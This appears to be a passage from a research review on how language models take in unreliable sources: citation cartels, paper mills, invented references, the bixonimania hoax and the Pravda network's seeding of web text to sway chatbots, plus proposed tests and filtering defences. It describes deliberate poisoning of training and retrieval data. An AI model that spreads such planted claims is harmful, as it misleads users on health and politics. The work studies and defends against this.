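Slocum and colleagues varied the credibility of the names in their synthetic documents partly because of the work on implicit meta-learning, which suggests that the names should have affected belief. They did not, but the results can be reconciled in several ways.

One difference is that Schuster's models could use the source label while choosing, whereas a credible name in Slocum's documents could help only by changing what the model learned during training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Berglund's result shows that source reliability can have an effect through training.

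The amount of agreement also differed. Schuster's basic test pitted one table against another, whereas Slocum's training set had 40,000 documents supporting the claim and no synthetic documents against it. Such a large, one-sided corpus could hide a small effect of credibility. But replacing technical language lowered belief on some tests, so belief could still change on at least those tests.

The third explanation has more direct experimental support. Slocum's synthetic documents all supported the same claim, so names gave no information about which documents to believe. Krasheninnikov's model likewise ignored tags that had not predicted whether definitions were correct. Yet famous institutions also appear in pretraining text, where their names may well indicate reliability. If Slocum's model had learned that association, it did not carry over to the new documents. Perhaps a name in the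 middle of an article is a weaker cue than a tag at the start of every document.

Even an explicit denial can have little effect in training. In another of Krasheninnikov's experiments, the model trained on statements that an alias "is" or "isn't" a certain person, without the earlier stage that taught it about tags. It linked the alias to the person more strongly after "is" than after "isn't" when asked directly, but not when asked about facts such as where the person lived. This result makes it less surprising that the name of a respected university has no effect.

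## Citation cartels and literatures that cite themselves

A scientific paper's citations to other papers, like the names of its authors and institutions, are a sign of its reliability. A claim with dozens of citations looks well established, but each citation supports it only as well as the evidence it leads to. If forty papers cite one review for a claim, and the review cites four experiments, the claim rests on those four experiments.

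A citation cartel is a group of authors or journals that cite one another far more than their subject matter explains. *Mining the online infosphere* (2021) dates the first reports of such groups to the late 1990s. The aim is often to raise a journal's impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a year. Many universities and funders use it to judge research. In a case that attracted attention in 2011, two papers cited one journal so often that its impact factor rose by 25 percent.

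### Observed and expected citations

Journals in the same field cite one another a great deal anyway, so frequent mutual citation isn't suspicious in itself. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, therefore compare the citations from one journal to another with the number that the journals' sizes and fields would predict. Within a single field, the expected number is

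(citations the citing journal makes × citations the cited journal receives) / all citations in the field.

For journals in different fields, the formula also takes account of how often the two fields cite each other.

Suppose the journals in one field make 10,000 citations, all to one another. A and B are small journals, and C is a large one.

| Citing and cited journal | Citations the first makes | Citations the second receives | Expected | Observed |
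|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cites B | 500 | 400 | 20 | 120 |
| B cites A | 400 | 500 | 20 | 90 |
| A cites C | 500 | 2,000 | 100 | 110 |
| C cites B | 2,000 | 400 | 80 | 70 |

A cites B and C about equally often, but only the citations to B are excessive. If citations varied at random around the expected number, A would cite C at least 110 times in about one year out of six, and would practically never cite B 120 times.

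The program keeps a link only if it is excessive and most of its citations go to papers from the last two years, which are the ones that affect the impact factor. It then calculates what share of each journal's citations these links account for. It drops any journal that neither makes nor receives at least 15 percent of its citations within the group, recalculates the shares, and repeats this until no more journals drop out. A and B both stay, because B receives 30 percent of its citations from A and A receives 18 percent of its citations from B.

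Kojaku and colleagues applied the method to 48,821 journals and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019, averaging four journals each. They compared these with 22 groups that Journal Citation Reports, the annual ranking that publishes impact factors, had suspended for citing each other excessively. The method found 12 of the 22, including 11 by the year of their suspension. It missed some of the others because the database lacked the relevant citations. Three standard methods for finding densely connected groups found none of the 22.

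Most of the groups the program found had never been suspended, and some have innocent explanations. Two crystallography journals cited one paper 594 times because they required authors who used certain software to cite that paper. A journal about Keats and Shelley published an annual bibliography with 40 pages of references, which raised the impact factors of seven other literature journals. Other cases look worse. In one year, 52 papers in a mathematics journal cited recent work in a second journal with the same chief editor, and 107 of their 126 authors had never cited that journal before.

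Excessive citation therefore doesn't prove collusion. Even where there was collusion, the papers may be right, because a cartel can cite good research. But citations that an editor arranged aren't evidence for or against the cited claims, so a reader should give them no weight.

### One claim about a muscle disease

A literature can also come to support itself when researchers have not agreed to cite one another. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had stated this as likely or as fact.

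Greenberg collected every English-language paper in the medical database PubMed that discussed whether β amyloid and its precursors were abnormally present in the muscle fibres. He found 242 papers, with 675 citations supporting their statements. He sorted the papers by whether they contained experimental data on the claim, and the citations by whether they supported or criticised it.

| | In favor of the claim | Against the claim |
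|---|---|---|
| Main papers with experimental data | 4 | 6 |
| Share of the 214 citations to these papers | 94% | 6% |
| Citations in the whole network | 636 | 21 |
| Chains of citations in the whole network | 220,553 | 28 |

The contrary data were not obviously weaker than the supportive data. Three independent laboratories had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients, and five or fewer in the other seven, out of the thousands in a typical tissue sample. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The four papers also had technical weaknesses, such as omitting the number of affected fibres.

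The same laboratory had published two of the six contrary papers. In them, it reported that some of the molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in patients with other diseases. Its members never cited one of these papers again, although they made 104 citations about β amyloid to other experimental papers. Greenberg concluded that the bias was against the unwelcome results, not against the people who reported them.

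Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive citation chains grew 777-fold. Greenberg calls this growth "amplification". Chains multiply quickly because each new paper that cites a review inherits all the review's connections. Four reviews with no new data on the claim, all by the group behind the supportive experiments, lay on 95 percent of the chains.

Citations also distorted the claims of the papers they cited. One laboratory found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation, and over ten years the three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation chains. In another case, a paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but dropped the hedge, stating that the deposits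 come before other damage. Of 37 citations for this timing, nine led to papers that did not address it.

The claim then became a reason for further research. Seventeen papers described animals or cells that made too much of the protein as models of the disease, and 31 of their 32 citations to the experimental papers went to the four supportive ones. Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and eight contained citations that were biased or presented hypotheses as facts.

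To see how much the omissions mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities, by a standard measure similar to those search engines use to rank pages. His study shows that the claim's authority did not depend on an accumulation of evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, because he did no experiments on muscle.

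Greenberg's tentative explanation is an information cascade, in which people find it advantageous to accept the prevailing view over what they know themselves. Many authors may never have seen the contrary results, because no review mentioned them. Repeating the accepted view also made it easier to publish and win grants. None of this requires a conspiracy, but the authors' mistakes were hardly independent, because one group produced both the key experiments and the key reviews.

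Someone who had read only the reviews would have thought the claim had broad support. A language model trained on all 242 papers would be in a slightly better position, because its training data would include the contrary experiments. But those experiments would appear among hundreds of statements that didn't mention them, and the model would have to infer that most of those statements went back to one laboratory.

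### Paper mills

Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality research papers, or places on their author lists. According to *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, some also sell citations to the papers they produce. A mill can therefore produce a false result and also the papers that appear to support it.

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, combined several experts' lists of suspected paper-mill articles, for a total of 32,786. The number published each year had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for scientific papers in general. Better detection may explain part of that growth, as the researchers acknowledge, and most such papers probably remain undetected. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer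 research* (2026) estimates that more than 400,000 were published over the past 20 years. *Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli, 2026) searched social media channels for papers on sale, which led to 2,062 published papers in the proceedings of 366 engineering and computing conferences. They made up nearly a quarter of the papers at the worst affected conference.

The clearest evidence that paper-mill articles cite one another comes from a study of cancer research. The statistician Adrian Barnett and his colleagues used a language model to screen 33,159 papers from 20 leading journals for text patterns typical of retracted paper-mill articles. It flagged 4,085 (12.3 percent). *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (Rediff, 2026) reports that the flagged papers received 50 to 100 percent more citations than the others within one to three years of publication, but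 had fewer readers. Most of the papers they cited, and most of those that cited them, were also flagged. In two of the journals, 57 percent of citations came from flagged papers, according to Xu Yue's Chinese-language report *Paper mills' fake papers are cited twice as often as real ones* (2026).

Xu also reports that Adam Day, who founded a company that analyses scholarly data, warned that the screening tool sometimes flags genuine papers. Barnett replied that such mistakes would not change the overall trends in so large a sample. Papers on the same narrow subject might also share wording and references, which would make flagged papers cite each other even without manipulation. It is harder to explain the low readership by a shared subject. A language model will rarely have evidence about readership, because download counts do not appear in the text of papers as citations do.

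Some of these papers are also cited outside the group. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill, which patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited. Someone writing a guideline may have no connection to the mill but also no independent evidence for the findings they cite, and a reader who sees only the citation would take it for external support.

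### Which papers models recommend

When language models suggest references, they favor papers that are already highly cited. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) found that this bias was stronger in the models' suggestions than in reference lists written by people. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), the models in those experiments also favored recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues. A follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), again found a consistent bias toward highly cited work.

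A highly cited paper appears in more reference lists and summaries, so its title occurs more often in a model's training data. A model that answers from memory doesn't look up citation counts, so its preference for highly cited papers may be another effect of repetition rather than a judgement about scientific authority.

The suggested references also fit together. Algaba and colleagues found that they were well connected to the network of papers around the paper that needed them. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues had GPT-4o write reference lists from memory for 10,000 papers, producing about 275,000 references. The pattern of links resembled that of human reference lists, but the content of the cited papers distinguished the model's lists from human ones. A model can therefore produce a list with the structure of a well-researched bibliography without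 consulting any sources.

To study what models use citations for, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, hid citation sentences in 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to write replacements. The models criticised the work they cited significantly less than the human authors did. They also cited popular and older papers too often, especially when contrasting one result with another, where human authors more often chose recent, little-known work.

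This habit could do harm in a literature like the one on β amyloid, where hardly anyone cited the papers with contrary results. A model with these tendencies would probably cite the four supportive experiments and miss the rest, much as the human authors did. But Liu and colleagues also found a difference that works against cartels. Human authors often cited people close to them in the co-author network, especially for support, while the models cited more distant authors.

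Together with the findings on paper mills, these results suggest that inflated citation counts make models recommend fraudulent papers more often. This is an inference from separate studies, and it applies only to recommendations, since a model may suggest a famous paper as a reference without accepting its claims.

### Invented references and retracted papers

Some citations refer to papers that don't exist. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that found fabricated references in 2,564 papers. Most had one or two, but in a paper on bladder surgery, 18 of 30 references were false. Each false reference fit the paper's narrow subject and listed real urologists as authors. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that, by the same audit, about one in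 277 papers added to PubMed in 2026 has fabricated references. One journal article cited invented preprints about a disease that doesn't exist.

Such references could make a claim more convincing to a model that reads it. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred any named source to none, but those names were only labels on tables. A scientific reference gives a model more to assess, such as whether its title is relevant to the claim. An experimenter could measure the effect by giving a model the same answer with genuine, irrelevant, invented or no references and comparing how often it accepts each version.

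Retractions test whether a model takes in a correction from outside a paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models' training data extended at least nine months past that date, and none of the models could search the web.

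| Model | Retracted papers it recognised as retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% |

Given the titles and abstracts of ordinary papers, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers. They had evidently learned about some of the real retractions, but often gave the wrong reasons for them. When they missed a retraction, they often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention one.

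Asking several models would not have helped much. All three missed the same 125 retractions, while Thelwall calculated that they would have had about 98 misses in common if their errors were independent. The models' training texts probably overlap, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

The models also could not make up for missing knowledge by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the methods of published articles, Gemma 3 reported errors in nearly all of them, so its reports could not be used to distinguish bad papers from good ones.

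Models recognise famous fiction far more reliably than they recognise these retractions, perhaps because most discussion of a retracted paper dates from before the retraction. Many fraudulent papers have no retraction notice for models to learn from. Richardson and colleagues found 2,213 articles connected by duplicated images, and journals had retracted only about a third of them.

A model can fail to recognise a retraction without relying on the retracted result. An earlier study by Thelwall and others came closer to addressing reliance, and suggested that models without web access might never take a retraction into account when asked about the paper's subject. An audit of reliance would have to separate answers that depend on the retracted paper from answers the model could have based on other research, since a retracted paper's conclusion may still be true.

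### A test with a real citation network

None of these experiments trained a model on the papers of a known cartel, so they leave open whether mutual citation makes a model believe a claim. Greenberg's network would suit such a test because he published the exact wording of every statement and a list of the citations between them. Researchers could replace the protein and the disease with invented names, so that the model would start with no belief about the claim, and then train copies of the model on different versions of the literature.

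One version would keep the original citations. Another would repeat the same statements equally often and in the same style, but cite papers on unrelated subjects. If the first version produced more belief, the links between the papers would have added something beyond repetition. The irrelevant references might also have reduced belief in the second version, so a third version should leave out references.

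Another pair of corpora would test whether the model responds to independence. Each would add one experiment with the same supportive result, run in one corpus by the laboratory behind the original four and in the other by an unconnected laboratory. The independent result should raise the model's belief more. If both results had the same effect, and the original citations raised belief above its level in the version without references, then the model's belief would depend on the claim's connections but not on the independence of its support.

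## Bixonimania and the Pravda network

In spring 2024, a researcher in Gothenburg made up an eye disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it, and published two blog posts and two short papers about it. That November, a dermatology paper cited research on the disease. In the same year, the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda, published more than 3.6 million articles. Chatbots have repeated claims from both the bixonimania texts and the Pravda network, so evidently a false claim doesn't need to appear in a large amount of text for chatbots to repeat it.

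### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in the answers of language models. She invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly turns people's eyelids pink if they get too much blue light from screens. She chose the name to warn doctors that the condition was fake, since mania is a psychiatric term and "no eye condition would be called mania", as NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* quotes her.

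| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | First paper appears |
| 6 May 2024 | Second paper appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that cites one of the papers |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease probably made up, and days later calls it real |
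| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server that hosted the second paper withdraws it |

Both papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), credited to four invented authors, presents a program that recognises the disease in photographs with 92 percent accuracy. It then calls this an impressive feat, given that "this entire paper is made up". The conclusion lists the disease's "fictional nature" among the reasons it is hard to diagnose. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Both credit their funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented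 a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

Even apart from the jokes, the papers have very little internal coherence. The second paper's abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, but its tables list fifty in each. The control group receives no blue light, yet spends 5.5 hours a day with devices that emit it. The results depend on skin types "Q-Z" on a scale that runs from I to VI. Both papers define blue light as wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. Neither preprint cites the other, and several of the works they do cite have "bixonimania" in the title and are dated 2022 or 2023, before anybody had published the word. The papers' claims agree on little more than pink eyelids, blue light and rarity.

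Chatbots repeated claims about bixonimania anyway, and Smithsonian magazine, drawing on the report in *Nature*, lists several of their answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. NDTV adds that the search engine Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, the figure in the first preprint.

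These examples don't show how often chatbots made the mistake. Some of the answers were to questions that already named the disease. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she gave only symptoms, the chatbot began with conjunctivitis and allergies. It arrived at bixonimania after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

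The disease also entered the medical literature. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in northern India. In a passage on screen time, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a preprint for it. The journal *Cureus* retracted the article after *Nature* asked about it. In *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Tangermann quotes the retraction notice, which mentions three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease".

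Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, because they could now find it in a peer-reviewed journal, though she did not measure this. The dermatologists had no evidence for bixonimania beyond the preprint, so their article added no external support.

Newer models did not reject the disease reliably at first. In March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but said it was real when asked again a few days later. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information, and Google said that Gemini's early answer reflected an older model. Several chatbots have given correct answers since the *Nature* report. This is weak evidence that they have become better at judging research, because the web is now full of articles that call bixonimania a hoax, and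 models can learn from those that the disease is fictional. Testing whether models can now spot a fake disease unaided would require one that nobody has exposed.

### Why so little text was enough

The most likely explanation is a data void, a subject on which few reliable texts exist. Researchers first used the term for search engines. A search for "pink eyelids" returns pages by hospitals, opticians and patients, so a hoax would be only one result among many. In April 2024, a search for "bixonimania" could return only what Osmanovic Thunström had written. Nobody else had heard of the disease, so no one had published a page denying that it existed.

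Although there was a void around the word "bixonimania", doctors have written a great deal about red and discolored eyelids. That may be why the chatbot in the interview went through the ordinary diagnoses first. It had plenty of competing text to draw on until the conversation turned to screens and blue light.

The other common explanation is professional presentation. Osmanovic Thunström gave her invented author a university post because she assumed that models rank universities highly as sources. Some independent evidence suggests that medical style helps false claims gain acceptance. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, Omar and colleagues analysed 3.4 million prompts to 20 models in 2026 and found that safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language.

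But the dates suggest that the preprints were not necessary. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, and NDTV dates Gemini's to the same day. The first preprint appeared on 26 April. If the dates are right, the first two chatbots had only blog posts to draw on. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised at how quickly the blog posts had an effect.

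The scholarly form probably mattered more later on. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 points to the first preprint, and dermatologists would have been unlikely to cite a blog post. The form may also have hidden the jokes. The statements that the work is invented are in the methods, results, conclusions and acknowledgements, but not in either abstract. If search software passed only a title and an abstract to the model, it would have left out most of the warning signs.

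Prior plausibility could also have helped. Many people already believe that screens harm the eyes, and Banchhor and colleagues found a real association in their own patients: those with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours a day on screens, and those with severe ones averaged 6.6. A disease caused by blue light would readily explain this pattern. Osmanovic Thunström's experiment shows that a false claim can succeed without a coherent corpus, but it can't show how much each factor contributed, because she didn't publish a second disease with a less plausible cause, or one described only in blog posts.

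### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, consists of about 150 websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian, with names that refer to regions of Ukraine. A few others focus on themes such as NATO or the French president.

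Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* reports that Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation, says the network is based in Moscow.

The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, so the number of sites repeating a claim is very weak evidence of how many independent sources support it.

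The material gets some coherence from the propaganda it copies. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) describe Russian claims about the war as a system built on the idea that Ukraine has no history as a separate nation. If that were true, the Ukrainian state would be artificial, its government would be illegitimate, and the invasion could seem to correct an old injustice. A model that accepted the first claim might accept the others more readily. The audits of the Pravda network did not test this, because their questions were about separate news stories.

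Few people read the sites. One has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the network was aimed at language models instead of human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Low readership is only indirect evidence of this aim, because propagandists also exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets, and automatically copying large numbers of articles would help them do that too.

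### Two audits with very different results

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. A month later, four researchers in Manchester and Bern ran their own test and found a rate of 5 percent. Their paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), reports "little evidence to support the grooming theory".

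| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false stories that the network had spread | 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims |
| Answers | About 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |

The chatbots NewsGuard tested refuted the story in another 48 percent of responses and gave no answer in 18 percent. The total of 450 responses is an inference from NewsGuard's percentages and would mean three responses per chatbot for each story. Alyukov and colleagues asked each chatbot each of their 13 questions four times in each city.

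The mix of questions can't explain the gap. The second study collected 32 answers to each question, so it had 160 answers to the five questions from NewsGuard. Only 21 answers in the whole study supported a false claim. Even if all 21 had been answers to NewsGuard's questions, the rate on those questions would have been 13 percent.

A difference in counting explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. We can't check this from NewsGuard's report on the Pravda network, but its 2024 audit of another Russian network suggests how large the effect might be. In that audit, NewsGuard counted 152 of 570 answers as explicit disinformation and 29 as repeating the claim with a disclaimer, for a total of 31.75 percent. Without the 29, the rate would still have been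 26.7 percent.

The wording of the questions may matter more. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and did not publish the full set. A question that assumes a false story is true, or asks for an article about it, encourages the chatbot to repeat the story. The versions of NewsGuard's questions that Alyukov and colleagues wrote may have done this less. Their study also left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots, including Perplexity, Claude and Mistral's le Chat, and those six could have had higher rates than the four that both studies tested.

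The later date could have lowered the rate too. NewsGuard's report drew wide coverage in March, and every article that called one of the stories false added a correction where few had existed. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest of two of the stories, one claiming that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump and the other that President Zelensky had banned Trump's social network, Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both and linked to fact-checkers, but two questions are too few to establish a trend.

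The lower figure comes from the better documented study, but it is less precise than the study's 416 answers might imply. ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their verdict on a repeated question only 3 or 4 percent of the time, so a second answer added little information. In effect the study tested four chatbots on 13 questions. NewsGuard's audit is also limited by its small number of stories, 15. In both cases the researchers picked claims because the network had spread them, so neither rate estimates how often an ordinary user would meet Russian disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues think this would be rare, since a user would have to ask a very specific question on a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail.

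### Data voids and deliberate seeding

To test whether grooming or data voids explained the results, Alyukov and colleagues looked at when chatbots cited a Pravda site. They reasoned that successful grooming should produce these citations on all kinds of questions, while a data void should produce them only where little else was available. The table gives their counts, with the number of answers calculated from the study's design.

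| Questions | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 on obscure claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The pattern fits the data void explanation. The obscure questions concerned details of supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, which reputable media had never reported or debunked. NewsGuard's questions may show the same tendency. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda citations for the question of whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social.

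Of the 34 answers that linked to a Pravda site, only four used it to support the false claim. About twenty warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and about ten treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports". This last group is also worrying, because a reader would think the matter was unsettled. Only one of the 30 answers that did not support the claim explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

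However, data voids and deliberate seeding can work together. The Pravda network publishes the pages, and a search returns them when there is nothing better to find. Osmanovic Thunström's hoax depended on both, because she planted texts on a subject where there were no others. Lawfare describes how a false story can saturate fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it by accident. Alyukov and colleagues also acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. Their results count against the idea that sheer volume has made chatbots treat the network as reliable on every subject, but they don't rule out its influence on subjects where it has little competition.

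The test also has trouble detecting an effect of training. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing a Pravda site. The more relevant answers are therefore the 17 that supported a false claim without a Pravda link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

Gemini's errors could come from training, other websites or a tendency to agree with the question. It also changed its verdict on a repeated question 17 percent of the time, which looks more like uncertainty than a settled belief.

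### Training or retrieval

News reports often confuse the two routes by which planted text can reach a chatbot's answer, training and retrieval. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training, but the article quotes NewsGuard saying that the network was "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy also states that the network's articles enter training data. NewsGuard's audit measured the chatbots' answers, which don't show which route the text took.

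A search engine can drop a site overnight, and a chatbot that relies on that engine will then stop retrieving the site's pages. But a claim learned in training remains until the developer retrains or replaces the model, and it tends to withstand challenges better than a claim in the prompt.

The timing suggests that chatbots initially got bixonimania from retrieval. Copilot and Gemini described the disease four weeks after the first blog post. Developers normally stop collecting text months before they release a model, so the word probably wasn't in either model's training data. Osmanovic Thunström built the experiment around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, but she also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the live web. By 2026 the preprints had been online long enough to enter training data, so ChatGPT's changing answers could have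 come from training, from retrieval, or from searching on one occasion and not on the other.

The Pravda links in Copilot's answers are direct evidence of retrieval. Evidence that a model learned such material in training would have to come from a model without web access. Bixonimania is unusually well suited to this test because we know when the word first appeared. A researcher could ask two versions of a model about it, one trained on text from before March 2024 and one trained on text up to, for example, the end of 2025. If only the later version linked the name to pink eyelids and blue light, it must have learned this in training. The researcher should also ask about a disease name that nobody has published, since some models will describe any disease a user mentions.

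The reverse test would keep the model fixed and change the search results. If removing one page changed the answer, that page had affected it.

The Pravda network is harder to study because it copies its material. A model without web access that repeated one of the false stories could have learned it from the network, from the state media that published it first, or from a fact-checker that quoted it. To isolate the network's contribution, a developer would have to train two models, one with the network's pages and one without. Before deciding whether that is worthwhile, researchers could at least count those pages in a public training corpus, such as Olmo 3's.

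Kamińska and Klynina's audit comes closer to measuring an effect of training, though not of this network. They compared four open-weight models, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and three versions of it that developers had finetuned for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. They asked about ten disputed claims, such as the denial of the killings at Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. For each claim, a model had to divide 100 percent between two opposing positions. Since all four models had the same starting point, differences between them come from their later training.

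Unexpectedly, a Ukrainian-oriented model showed the weakest resistance to Russian disinformation when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. The researchers conclude that the composition of the training text, the languages it covers and the form of the question matter more than the community a model is meant for. So a training corpus's expected political leaning is a poor guide to what the model will say. But finetuning for a language mostly teaches a model to write and follow instructions in that language, and the study did not compare corpora that differed only in how much propaganda they contained.

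### Defences

Some developers try to remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared two trillion tokens of text for a model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde first removed pages from blacklisted websites, including sites that authorities in the EU have banned for spreading propaganda. Latvia's media regulator publishes one such list. This kind of filter removes pages based on their source, so it works however consistent or well written they are. It misses propaganda on new sites that are not yet listed, and copies of banned sites' text on sites that are not banned.

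Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

Because the filter selected text by subject, it must have deleted accurate Russian-language articles about the war along with propaganda. This may have created a small data void in Russian. The model would then have fewer accurate articles to draw on when it encountered a false claim elsewhere, such as in a web search. The model's benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension, school subjects and general knowledge, so it is unclear whether the filters made it more accurate about the war.

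Removing duplicates also helps defend against a network of copied articles. Tilde's program compared five-word sequences and deleted a document if more than half of it consisted of paragraphs that largely repeated earlier text. This keeps one report from counting as 150, which matters because models give weight to repeated text. For English, the company relied on earlier curators to have removed duplicates.

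Measurements of another Russian campaign, Storm-1516, suggest how much such a rule would catch. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the campaign's websites. Nearly 10 percent shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent in a sample from the mainstream press. A rule with that threshold would therefore miss about nine in ten of the campaign's articles. These articles also contained about a third as many quotations as the mainstream ones. A filter could treat few quotations as a sign of thin sourcing, although plenty of honest writing has few quotations too.

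Alyukov and colleagues recommend warnings for chatbots that search the web. Some search engines already display a banner when a query falls into a data void, though not consistently, and they could pass this warning to the chatbot. A chatbot asked about bixonimania in April 2024 could then have replied that only a few recent pages mentioned the word and no medical reference work did. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that search companies work with news organisations to publish reliable reports on neglected subjects before someone else fills the gap.

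Sources on bixonimania were corrected late. The article in *Cureus* went uncorrected for sixteen months. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), three days after the *Nature* report, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". That information had been in the preprint's text for almost two years.

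## Pseudolaw, crank science and conspiracy theories in deployed models

Bixonimania reached chatbots' answers because almost nobody else had written about it. Far more has been written about pseudolaw, which consists of rules that sound like law and often cite real statutes, but that no court accepts. Its proponents have produced books, templates, videos and court filings for decades, and judges have rebutted it at length. *Pseudolaw and sovereign citizens* (Hobbs, 2026) calls it a "separate legal universe" with an internal coherence of its own.

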